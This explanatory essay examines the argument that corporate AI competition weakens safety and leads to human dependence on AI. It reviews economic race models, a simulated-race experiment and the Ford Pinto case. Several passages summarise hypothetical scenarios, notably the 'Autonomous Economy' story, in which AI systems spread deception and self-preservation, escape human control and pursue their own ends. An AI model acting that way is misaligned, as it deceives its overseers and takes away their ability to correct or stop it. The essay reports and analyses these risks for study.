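# The corporate AI race: how competition may weaken safety and pass economic control to AI

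## The 2023 argument and its two halves

The corporate AI race is the competition between companies to develop, release and adopt artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals do. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argued that this competition endangers humanity in two ways. It rewards companies that release AI systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. It also pushes companies to replace people with AI, task by task, until people depend on systems they no longer understand or control. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organization that Hendrycks directs.

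Both dangers start with competition between companies, but they have little else in common. Early release causes harm when AI systems fail, whereas dependence would grow fastest if they worked well. A reader could therefore accept one half of the argument and reject the other. Evidence about rushed chatbots, for example, doesn't show whether workers forget how to do their jobs.

### One of four sources of risk

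Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks from AI into four groups by cause. Malicious use is intentional harm, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. Organizational risks are accidents inside the companies and laboratories that build AI. Rogue AIs pursue their own goals and escape human control, a risk whose cause is internal to the AI systems. The fourth risk is the AI race, whose cause they call "environmental/structural".

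A structural cause lies in the situation people face, not in anyone's wishes or a fault in the machine. A race can lead to disaster even if no executive wants one, and if a board replaced a reckless executive with a careful one, the pressure from rivals would remain.

The race chapter of the 2023 Overview covers rivalry between armies and, in section 3.2, between companies. The paper's risk categories also overlap. In one example, a company in a hurry saves money on information security, its model leaks, and people who want to do harm get hold of it. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues stress that catastrophes can happen without competition. They cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl explosion, both in 1986, as disasters that happened under little competitive pressure. This concession is sensible, but it makes their own case harder to prove, because an accident at a competing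 firm does not by itself show that competition caused it.

### From rivalry to unsafe systems

Section 3.2 opens by granting that competition between companies can give consumers more useful products. Hendrycks and colleagues then name two faults. Those who gain most from a business may disregard the harm it does to others, and firms under intense competition look to short-term profit even where it brings a long-term risk to society. The reasoning that follows is continuous prose in the original. As numbered premises, the early-release argument comes to this:

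1. A company gains an advantage by offering a product first, even if the product is not the safest.
2. Safety effort, meaning the time, money and computing power a firm spends on making a product less likely to cause harm, delays release.
3. A careful company therefore risks losing to a careless one, and even companies that would rather go slowly speed up in order to survive.
4. Companies in a hurry put more work into what their AI can do than into its safety, so their safety measures may fall short.
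5. As AI grows more powerful, companies may release highly capable systems before anyone properly understands how to make them safe.

The argument relies mainly on four ideas from economics. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had already applied them to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three were at OpenAI.

The opening premise assumes a *first-mover advantage*, the benefit a firm gains from entering a market before its rivals. A software company that signs up customers early can keep many of them because switching suppliers would be expensive and troublesome. Askell and colleagues warn that this advantage does not always exist. Latecomers can build on the leader's research and see what customers want before they spend, and some economists argue that entering late is often more profitable. Askell and colleagues say their analysis covers the more pessimistic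 cases, in which being first is at least moderately valuable. The 2023 argument depends on the same assumption but includes no support for it.

An *externality* is a cost of a firm's action that falls on others, so the firm has little reason to consider it. When a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian, part of the harm falls on someone who never bought the car. Harm from AI could also fall on outsiders, and Askell and colleagues add that it may be too diffuse to trace to one company, or too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

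In a *race to the bottom*, each competitor lowers a standard because the others do, and all end up worse off. If one toymaker skips a month of testing to reach the shops before Christmas, its rivals skip theirs too, and the toys become more dangerous without anyone gaining a lead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that AI developers likewise keep roughly the same positions in the race, but with less safety than they would prefer.

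A race to the bottom is a *collective action problem*, a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each expects to gain by not cooperating. In a price war, for example, each shop cuts its prices because the others do, and all of them earn less. But customers benefit, and antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to end price wars, so a collective action problem among companies is not in itself a reason for alarm. Askell and colleagues worry about a race on safety because it resembles pollution, where the public loses along with the firms.

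Hendrycks and colleagues cite Microsoft as evidence that this is already happening. When the company launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race was starting that day, and within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Bhopal gas leak as evidence that competition can kill. The Microsoft remarks are good evidence of hurry, but they do not show how much testing Microsoft would have done without a rival, which is what the argument is about.

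This half of the argument has since become a standard entry in catalogs of AI risk. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which merges many earlier lists, has a category called "competitive dynamics" that mainly covers AI companies cutting corners on safety to stay ahead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, keeps the category and defines its danger as the release of unsafe and error-prone systems, without mentioning dependence on AI.

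### From cheaper labor to dependence

The dependence argument starts from the same rivalry and runs through the labor market:

1. AI systems will do a growing range of tasks faster, more cheaply and better than employees do.
2. Companies that replace employees with AI gain an advantage, and companies that refuse lose out to them.
3. As AI systems do more of the work, business becomes faster and more complex, until people struggle to follow it.
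4. People respond with more delegation, which means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make or approve.
5. Once AI does nearly all intellectual labor, and eventually physical labor too, people have little reason to acquire knowledge and skills.
6. Humanity loses the know-how to run its civilization, cannot do without AI, and no longer has effective control.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses to use AI to a clothing maker that keeps its hand looms while its rivals buy industrial ones. They expect AI to have a larger effect than the loom did, because earlier machines made workers more productive, while AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision) could take over the whole job. A human-level agent could by definition do whatever a person can, and a company could run many copies of it around the clock. They answer the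 objection that people working with AI will always beat AI alone by pointing to chess, where human-computer teams once outplayed computers on their own but arguably no longer do.

AI research is one of the jobs that AI may take over. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and suggest that they might make several decades of progress in a few months. This links the two halves of the argument, because automation that pushes people out of research would also shorten the time left to make the next systems safe.

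They call the end state *enfeeblement*, a term they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) quotes Russell's image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", but objects that losing know-how is less damaging than engaging less deeply with the world and with each other. That may well be right about what makes a life good, but know-how is what matters for control.

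Enfeeblement is also different from poverty. In the 2023 argument, mass unemployment could leave people dependent on whoever owns the AI systems, and a government could in principle relieve that by sharing out the proceeds. But Hendrycks and colleagues add that people might depend completely on the systems themselves even if society provided for all the unemployed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already described a further loss, which involves no decline in skill. If machines could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would have nothing to trade and so no leverage over what the machines did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a fuller account of how people might lose influence step by step.

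The motive for delegation is less clear than the numbered premises suggest. In an earlier, shorter version of the argument, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) listed enfeeblement among eight "speculative" hazards and wrote that organizations might cede control to AI to keep up with an accelerating world. The 2023 passage on enfeeblement gives convenience as the reason. An agreement among rivals could slow the process if organizations delegate to keep up with each other. But if they delegate because it is convenient, even a monopolist would do so, and ending the race would not prevent the outcome.

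### The "Autonomous Economy" story

The 2023 Overview illustrates the process with a short story. People begin by handing over simple jobs such as drafting emails. The AI systems do these well, so people give them more, with less supervision. Companies automate whole departments, and their competitors follow because they fear falling behind. AI systems now deal mostly with one another, at a speed no manager can match, so it makes sense to leave them still more decisions. Eventually the economy runs without people. Nobody has much reason to learn anything, many prefer AI companions to human company, and some campaign for AI rights, which rules out switching off certain systems. Nobody can stop the systems when they start to pursue their own ends at human expense.

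*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), published a few months earlier, describes in more detail how supervision might lapse. In a scenario that Hendrycks labels speculative and far from certain, people check the output of AI systems carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to save effort. They then set vaguer goals and give the systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire so that the systems can carry out those goals.

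The "Autonomous Economy" story closes section 3.3 of the 2023 Overview, on evolutionary pressures, and contains a premise that section 3.2 lacks. In the story, companies keep copying whichever AI systems perform best and unwittingly spread traits such as deception and self-preservation. The spread of these traits turns dependence into catastrophe. Without this premise, the corporate argument still ends with humanity losing its skills and control, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an existential risk in itself, but not with AI systems that act against people's interests.

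### The strongest claim and its intended readers

At the end of section 3.2, Hendrycks and colleagues write that if nations and companies cannot agree to end their AI races, that failure would be "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe", meaning one from which humanity could not recover. This is why they propose remedies as far-reaching as public control of general-purpose AI. Their claim is easier to defend but harder to test because it is so broad and unspecific. They attach no probability to it and do not compare the race with each of the other three sources of risk. The claim also covers the military race, so it could be true even if corporate competition proved fairly harmless. And because they describe races as increasing the other risks, even a disaster that began with a leaked model could count as support for it.

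According to a footnote on the paper's first page, its authors usually write for empirical AI researchers but wrote this one for a wide audience, with imagery, stories and a simplified style. Section 3.2 accordingly offers examples but no measurements, such as how much safety effort companies give up when a rival draws near or how much skill people lose when AI takes over their work. Hendrycks later made the paper the first chapter of a 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, where he called it a brief and informal description that comes before more rigorous chapters. The Center for AI Safety was less guarded when it announced the paper in *AI Safety Newsletter 11*, writing as though it were well known that AI developers skimp on safety, while the paper mostly uses "may" and "could".

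### Which links evidence can reach

Most of the early-release argument can be tested with ordinary research. Economists can measure whether being first is profitable in a given market, and whether firms spend less on safety as competition increases. The most useful evidence would come from comparing similar firms under stronger and weaker competition, or the same developer before and after a competitor's launch. The final premise is a prediction about AI systems far more capable than those of 2023. Evidence from the car and aircraft industries can show that the incentive is real, but not how much damage such an AI system would do if it were badly tested, or whether anyone could recall it.

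The half of the argument about dependence relies mostly on prediction. Researchers can measure whether AI does a task more cheaply, whether firms that adopt it outgrow those that do not, whether people stop checking its work, and whether they lose an ability once a machine takes it over. The prediction is that these effects on individuals and firms will extend to a whole civilization. If a thousand accountants could no longer do the books by hand, the harm would be minor. Enfeeblement requires that nobody can, that the same is true in nearly every trade, and that relearning has become too slow or too expensive.

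Heavy use of AI would not be enough to establish the dependence argument. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare future AI to the internet, which people still run even though it has no simple off-switch. Supporting evidence would have to show that people are losing the ability to check, correct or stop what AI systems do, and that they fail to regain it when they try.

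## Why competing firms may spend too little on safety

According to the early-release argument, a careful firm loses to a careless one even if neither wants a disaster. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can check whether the incentives alone lead there. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to get there sooner by skimping on precautions. Their model has six quantities:

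- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. Chance assigns each team a value between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- *µ* is the highest capability a team can have. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success.
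- *Δ* is the lead, the gap in capability between the best team and the next best.

A team's score is its capability *c* minus its safety level *s*, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and giving them all up raises its score as much as one extra unit of capability. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it does not care who wins when *e* = 0 and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

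### How a small lead makes the winner dangerous

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without letting the runner-up overtake. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level more than *Δ* below the leader's, so winning is worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The runner-up stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *Δ*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

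*s* = *Δ*/*e* if the lead is smaller than *e*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

When enmity is 0.5, a leader with a small lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If it chose 0.3 instead, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.2. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.2 to the runner-up, compared with 0.15 for staying behind. With a larger lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it takes every precaution.

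The most capable team always wins under these rules, so the race affects how dangerous the AI is but not who builds it. The runner-up's ability to overtake is enough to make the leader cut corners, even if the runner-up does nothing reckless.

Enmity matters as much as the lead. If *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. Among companies, the nearest equivalent to enmity is probably the gap in value between first and second place. A windfall clause, a promise to share extraordinary profits from AI, would narrow that gap. In the race model of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, such a promise can leave both the firms and society better off, even if the firms make it when the race is well underway.

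The number of teams and their knowledge of one another also change the risk. For *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can only assume that it has the same chance of winning as the others, which is one in five if there are five teams. Cutting a precaution hurts a team only if it wins, so a team that will probably lose has less reason to be careful. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, but weak teams rarely win. If capability matters enough, adding teams can make a race between such teams safer, because a weak winner becomes less likely.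 When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever a rival is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information surprising. They call it an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true. But if both *µ* and *e* are low in their model, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

These results depend on strong simplifications. Each team chooses its safety level once, only one team wins, and no customer, court or regulator reacts to what the teams do. The model also assumes that safety slows a team down. It adds to the verbal argument by showing when this slowdown becomes decisive, which depends on how close the rivals are and how much they mind losing.

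### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In Armstrong's model, each additional team adds its own capability to the race, so it is hard to tell whether the harm comes from the number of teams or from their greater combined capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) removes this ambiguity. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of finishing first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

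A firm with no rivals loses only time by spending more on safety, but a firm with rivals may let one of them reach AGI first. So when the same total of money, chips and researchers is split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Because the total resources are unchanged, the extra risk comes entirely from dividing them among competitors.

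Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Below it, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain, but above it, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an account published by the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

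Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning without a catastrophe is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to other firms, that a catastrophe is a loss of 2 for every firm, and that any winner has a 50% chance of causing one. Winning has an expected value of −0.5, so every firm would prefer that nobody won. But a firm that drops out while a rival continues has an expected value of −1, because it still faces the risk of catastrophe and has given up the prize. Each firm therefore does best to race if it expects the others to.

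Whether giving firms more resources improves safety depends on the same cutoff. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer in a market with few firms, because each firm has more to put into both speed and safety, but in a crowded market they raise the risk of catastrophe. A tax on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry of two or three firms.

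*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, treating investment in AGI as an option that a firm can use now or hold for later. Under certain conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. Both papers assume an enormous prize for coming first, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. If customers can easily switch to a later and better product, a firm has much less reason to accept an expected loss and risk a catastrophe.

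The Harris School account suggests the model explains why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. That may be right, but an executive who thinks the danger is small, or who believes their own company would be the safest winner, would act in much the same way.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

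A firm can spend too little on safety even if it has no rivals, because some of the harm its products cause falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats such externalities as a market failure. If an AI system helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, for example, the harm to the victim doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The report treats competition as a further pressure.

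The 2023 argument attributes underspending on safety to the race between firms. If most of the underspending instead comes from harm that firms do not pay for, a monopoly would underspend too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure the two causes separately.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three AI companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three companies' stakes.

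How large a reduction in danger would persuade a company to wait one more month? Gan calls this amount the hurdle and measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For a company in a race the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of a payoff's value that a company loses by getting it a month later. The sensitivity of the contest, *κ*, measures how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning, and *π* is the fraction of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize.

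Gan sets the number of companies *N* at 3, the discount rate *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. The first term, 0.75%, is three times the discount rate because a company that speeds up endangers all three companies' stakes but considers only its own. The second term, which represents the contest for the prize, adds 7.5%. A racing company will therefore wait a month only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three, none could gain on the others, and the pace would reflect the danger to all of them. The industry would then accept the delay for a cut of only 0.25%.

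That difference has a dramatic effect on the outcome:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

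Removing the contest alone closes about 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If the companies first have to count all the danger they create, removing the contest afterward closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's share of the problem therefore depends on the order of removal, and the average of the two orders is 65%. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, and the harm companies don't count becomes the larger cause.

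### What Gan's figures assume

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then set *κ* to the value that would make three companies choose to spend that half. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race that fast, rather than predicting how fast they race. In the resulting contest, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. This effect seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

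Under some starting assumptions, no value of *κ* fits. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, a company whose rivals spend half their computing power on research would do better to spend all of its own on research, or almost none. The fit also fails if a year's pause for safety research would reduce the danger too little, or if nearly all the danger comes from using powerful systems rather than training new ones.

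Gan's division of the blame fails most awkwardly when risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, companies' impatience and the harm they don't pay for are enough to push them past the 50% mark. The companies still race in that case, but competition isn't needed to explain why they pass that mark. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are between 5% and 10%. The comparison is loose because those surveys did not cover a full-speed takeoff, where the danger should be higher. Even so, a reader who shares the typical researcher's view has little reason to accept Gan's division of the blame.

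The model is also more about speed than safety effort, which Gan holds constant. In a separate calculation, every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety. The companies responded by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance was 4%. Racing companies offset part of the benefit of the extra safety work by going faster. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

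Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that risk rises with the number of competitors, although each of Gan's companies brings its own computing power. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. These figures assume that adding companies does not in itself make the industry more dangerous. If each company instead adds its own full share of danger, individual companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

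### One careful firm against a common rule

Suppose one of Gan's three companies alone cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the share that would be best for the industry if everyone adopted it. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would be achieved if the same limit bound all three. A milder cut to 10% does about as well in proportion, lowering the risk to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule.

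A voluntary promise by all three companies to go slowly would not last either. Once they had all slowed down, each could gain by speeding up, because the danger avoided by another month's delay is far below the 8.3% that a racing company would require before it would wait.

In the more hopeful model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more safety leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The disagreement with Gan is partly one of degree, since rivals in Gan's model also respond to a large cut. It also depends partly on the size of the prize. If one company makes a small cut in Gan's model, its rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, and speed up when it is small. Armstrong's model is the bleakest of the three, because a leader that raises its safety level above *Δ*/*e*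 loses to a more dangerous team.

Even under an agreement that binds everyone, a company would gain by secretly speeding up. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. This is compatible with Armstrong's result that ignorance is safer, because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and have no agreement to protect. Firms that have promised to go slowly need to know whether their rivals are doing so.

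In theory, open publication could replace the agreement. If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each company's work would add to a danger they all share. In Gan's model, the companies then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But real companies publish late and withhold some of their work, and foreign rivals can read whatever they release. Each of these either gives companies some reason to hurry again or is something the model doesn't cover.

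### What people did in a simulated race

All these results describe firms that calculate their interests perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) put people in a similar position. It randomly paired participants recruited online, and each played a company in a technological race.

In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. An unsafe choice also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone farthest won 100 points, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. That risk grew with the fraction of rounds in which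 the winner had chosen unsafe development. For a winner who had always done so, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people facing a maximum risk of 90% would play more safely than people facing 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict unsafe play. But both groups made unsafe choices 56% of the time on average, and appetite for risk did not predict unsafe play. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. That group played unsafe 64% of the time, so people did respond to risk when the difference was large enough.

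The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they had not specified in advance. The main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponent's last choice. In the fullest regression, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. That estimate is for a player whose own last choice had been safe and whose position in the race was average.

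Even this result depends somewhat on the method. The registered analysis of risk appetite used a different regression, which gave each group of players its own baseline. In that regression, the estimated effect of the opponent's last move was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some pairs may have been more willing to take risks than others, which could make the two players' choices similar even if neither influenced the other.

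The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this association was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the regression controlled for each player's opening move and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. Among players who had just chosen unsafe while their opponent chose safe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. These data are therefore too weak to show that falling behind drives unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han say that their regressions show associations, not the effect of one round's choice on the next.

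The experiment's design is its biggest limitation as evidence for the corporate argument. Every participant had a rival, and the rules of the contest were the same in all three groups. The experiment can therefore show how people behave within a race, but not how much of their unsafe play the race caused. Measuring that effect would require a comparison group of people playing alone, with the same choice between speed and safety and a prize for reaching a certain distance. Players also bore all the risk of their own choices, so the experiment leaves out harm to third parties, which gives a firm a reason to underspend on safety even without competitors.

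*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested the same game with two to five players, but the players were AI language models. Unsafe play did not rise steadily as the group grew. The pattern differed between models, and some that could recite the rules were poor at keeping track of the game or calculating payoffs. This is weak evidence against the prediction that more firms mean more risk, because a language model that has misunderstood the game shows little about how a company would play it. But this literature has no better test with human players.

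### When competition need not lead to a race to the bottom

Armstrong's model also includes conditions under which teams avoid a race to the bottom. The leader takes every precaution if it knows that its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. A company that overestimates its rivals will cut precautions it could have kept. Teams can also have little to gain from cutting corners if skill matters enough. If no team knows its own skill or that of its rivals, all of them choose complete safety once the importance of skill (*µ*) is at least the enmity (*e*) times the number of teams (*n*).

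Competition can even increase spending on safety if accidents cost the firm money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and can take business from the others. The chance to win business is an extra reason to invest, so competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. In both this example and Gan's contest, each firm is trying to take something from its competitors, and the effect on safety depends on whether speed or safety helps it do so.

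The result does not apply to the company that supplies the underlying AI model. In the main version of Tsoy's model, that company suffers no reputational damage and is not liable when an agency's chatbot goes wrong. It profits from safety only through the fees that agencies pay for a better model. Because it receives only part of the benefit, it may spend too little on safety. The 2023 argument is mostly about companies of this kind, so the result for travel agencies offers limited reassurance. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lesser errors, excluding catastrophic risks.

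In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a race to the bottom is only one of several outcomes, even when they allow for catastrophes. In their model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it privately first. Nobody knows beforehand whether the technology is safe, and the two systems tend to share the same faults. A firm that releases early gains a larger market share but also reveals to everyone whether the technology works.

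The outcome depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. At a fairly low probability, both firms may release too early because each fears losing the market. At a higher probability, each waits for the other to experiment on the public, and fewer firms release early than would be best for their combined profits. At a still higher probability, neither firm releases early, and competition makes no difference. A race to the bottom is more likely when first-mover advantages are stronger and when the two systems are more similar. The effect of similarity is worrying because many AI products rely on the same few underlying models.

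This gives some support to the hope that very frightening technology would make companies cautious, but it conflicts with the "suicide region", where firms keep racing at a loss. The results differ partly because of what a firm can gain by waiting. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm can watch its rival's release, learn from it and enter the market a little later with a smaller share. It can also withdraw an unsafe system and end the harm. If the winner takes the whole market, or nobody can recall the system after release, a firm may have little to gain by waiting.

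Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, could make firms consider damage they would otherwise ignore. Choi and colleagues show that the right amount of liability also depends on how much customers benefit from a product in ways the firm does not capture as profit. A single firm with no competitors chooses the socially best time to release its product only if the ratio of unpaid harm to the firm's liability equals the ratio of the customers' benefit to the firm's profit. With competitors, even well-chosen liability may not be enough, because firms still gain an advantage by releasing first.

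Courts may also find liability hard to apply. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design decision, and that responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders and users. Askell and colleagues warned that the damage could be more than any company or insurer can pay. Liability would then deter less, because a firm can lose no more than it owns.

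*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers an answer to this last problem. It argues that lesser disasters and existential ones would have the same cause, a system whose aims differ from those its developers intended. A developer about to release such a system cannot know how bad the result will be. The prospect of paying for a lesser disaster would therefore discourage the release, which would also reduce the risk of an existential one. This reasoning is sound as long as the two kinds of disaster share a cause and the developer expects that its responsibility for the lesser kind could be proved in court.

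## The Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and Bhopal

Hendrycks and colleagues support the argument about early release with three industrial disasters. The Ford Pinto's fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poison gas. Each time, a firm with competitors made decisions that lowered safety, and people died. It is harder to establish whether competition caused those decisions. The cases may show how competition can weaken safety, but they can't show how often it does, because they were picked for ending badly.

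### A car in 25 months

In the 1960s, Volkswagen and other foreign makers were winning American buyers with cars smaller than anything Ford built in the United States. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice president, wanted Ford to build a subcompact to compete with them. Ford's president, Semon Knudsen, preferred to leave that market to foreign makers, since Ford made good money on larger cars. Iacocca won, and the board approved the Pinto in January 1969. Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977), the article that made the car notorious, describes the dispute. The dispute is some evidence against the claim that firms race in order to survive, because Ford's own president thought the company could stay out of the subcompact market.

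Ford took about 25 months to get the Pinto from conception to production, compared with a usual 43. It saved much of that time by designing the car while making the machines that stamp and press its parts. This work, called tooling, takes about 18 months and normally starts when the design is nearly finished. By Mother Jones' account, the tooling was well underway when crash tests exposed the weak fuel tank, and by launch Ford had $200 million worth of tools in place. Iacocca had also limited the car's weight to 2,000 pounds and its price to $2,000.

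The California Court of Appeal gave the best-known official account of the Pinto's design in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). The court was reviewing a verdict against Ford, and the rules of appeal required it to resolve every conflict in the evidence in favor of the plaintiffs, so its account presents the strongest case against Ford.

According to that account, Ford settled the Pinto's styling before its engineering, and the styling determined where the fuel tank went. European and Japanese makers preferred to put a small car's tank above the rear axle, but Ford put the Pinto's behind it, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash and a bumper that was little more than a chrome strip. If a collision pushed the tank forward, exposed bolts on the axle's gear housing could puncture it. In Ford's crash tests, this happened at 21 miles per hour. In at least one test, fuel entered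 the driver's compartment through split seams. CaseBriefsCo's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, a digest of the case, attributes the split seams to poor welds and a lack of reinforcement.

How much Ford knew before it launched the Pinto in September 1970 depends partly on which tests one counts. Mother Jones reported that in eleven tests before production began, at an average of 31 miles per hour, only three cars kept their tanks intact. Ford had modified all three. One had a one-dollar, one-pound plastic shield in front of the tank, another had a steel plate behind it, and the third had a rubber lining inside it. Ford used none of these in the cars it sold. This broke no federal rule, because no standard for fuel leaks in rear-end collisions applied to cars until the 1977 model year.

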